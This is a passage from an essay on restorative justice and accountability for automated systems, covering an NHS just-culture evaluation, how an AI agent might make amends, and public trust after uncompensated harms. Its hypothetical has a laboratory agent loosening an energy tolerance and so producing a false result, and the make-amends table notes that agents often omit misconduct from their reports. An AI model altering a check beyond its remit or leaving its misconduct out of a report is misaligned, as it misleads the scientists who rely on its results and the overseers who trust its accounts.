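| Requests for counselling | Rose from 283 to 378 a year | Staff may have felt safer asking, or needed more help |
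| Estimated savings | About £2.5 million a year | The evaluators assumed that the policy caused half of all the savings they found |

The savings are particularly uncertain. Adjusted for inflation and acquisitions, salary costs fell from £157 million to £143 million in the first year of the policy, then rose to £154 million in the second. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from a single year.

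The evaluation had no comparison group. The evaluators interviewed mainly managers and other senior staff, who may have wanted the policy to look successful. Its authors included Dekker and two people who worked for the trust. According to NHS England (2021), the trust was working with Dekker on a study to highlight the economic case for the approach. Northumbria University has since reported that disciplinary investigations fell by 85 percent and suspensions by 95 percent, but the university runs courses on the method with the trust.

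These results make it fairly likely that staff were better off, but the evaluation did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm. It also reports no interviews with patients or families, so it can't show whether the people with the strongest claim to justice felt they had received it.

### What an AI agent could do to make amends

Restorative justice might suit AI agents better than punishment, because some of its steps don't require the wrongdoer to suffer. Suppose the laboratory's agent loosened the energy tolerance, and another research group wasted six months building on the false result.

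| Step | What the agent could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what happened | Supply its logs and an account of each change | Check the account, since agents often leave misconduct out of their reports |
| Apologize | Write an apology | Accept responsibility on behalf of the laboratory |
| Repair the damage | Find every affected result and rerun the simulations | Pay for the lost six months |
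| Act differently in future | Follow new instructions | Change the model, instructions or permissions, and test the change |
| Return to work | Resume the task | Decide when the tests justify trusting it again |

The agent could do much of the practical repair, perhaps faster than any scientist, but it would find it harder to make a convincing apology. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes how people who have been harmed express their reactions to get recognition, an apology and a change in behaviour from whoever harmed them. An agent can produce a perfect apology without losing anything, then repeat the act in its next session. The other research group would have more reason to believe an apology from the laboratory's director, who can promise new controls and lose face if they fail.

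*Technological Answerability* treats demanding answers as an important part of holding someone responsible. *Find the Gap* supports making automated systems more answerable to the people they affect, but accepts that machines can't answer for themselves as moral agents. A victim can still get useful answers from a machine, such as why it denied a loan or what it did to a file, provided someone has a duty to obtain them.

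Restorative justice also includes caring for the person who made the error. An AI agent has no obvious need for this, but the scientist who approved the agent's change might.

### When wrongs go unanswered

Justice could still affect safety if people stop trusting a system because nobody is held responsible for the harm it does. A control structure depends on outsiders for some of its feedback. For example, a pedestrian may be the only person to notice that a driverless car nearly hit a child, but may not report it if earlier complaints led nowhere.

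Danaher makes a broader version of this argument. He cites legal theorists who hold that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about punishment. If the law ignores those intuitions, people may lose trust in it and turn to vigilantism. Critics reply that the intuitions vary between cultures and can change. Kneer and Christen add that people's intuitions might change so much that they stop blaming companies that deserve it.

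There is some evidence of retaliation. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. Some may have been angry that nobody had been held accountable for her death, but others may have disliked having the vans tested on their streets. In the experiment with the unfair computer program, people paid to retaliate against a machine, but the game involved only small sums.

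There is better evidence that people withdraw their cooperation when a punishment seems unjust. Dutch controllers reported fewer incidents during the Schiphol prosecution, and some nurses said they would leave the profession after Vaught's conviction. Punishing somebody to satisfy the public could therefore make the people who work in a system less willing to cooperate.

The effect of losing public trust depends on what people use instead. If people angry about one death that no one was punished for moved a million miles of travel from Waymo's cars back to human drivers, the crash rates in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's comparison imply nearly three extra crashes. If the automated cars were more dangerous than human drivers, the same switch would prevent crashes.

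Companies can also answer for a harm without anyone being punished, by explaining it, paying for it and correcting the cause. Researchers could test whether this is enough to keep people cooperating. They could have an AI agent lose participants a little money in a paid task, then randomly give each participant no response, an explanation, compensation or news that the agent has been deleted. They could then compare how many participants in each group report the next fault.
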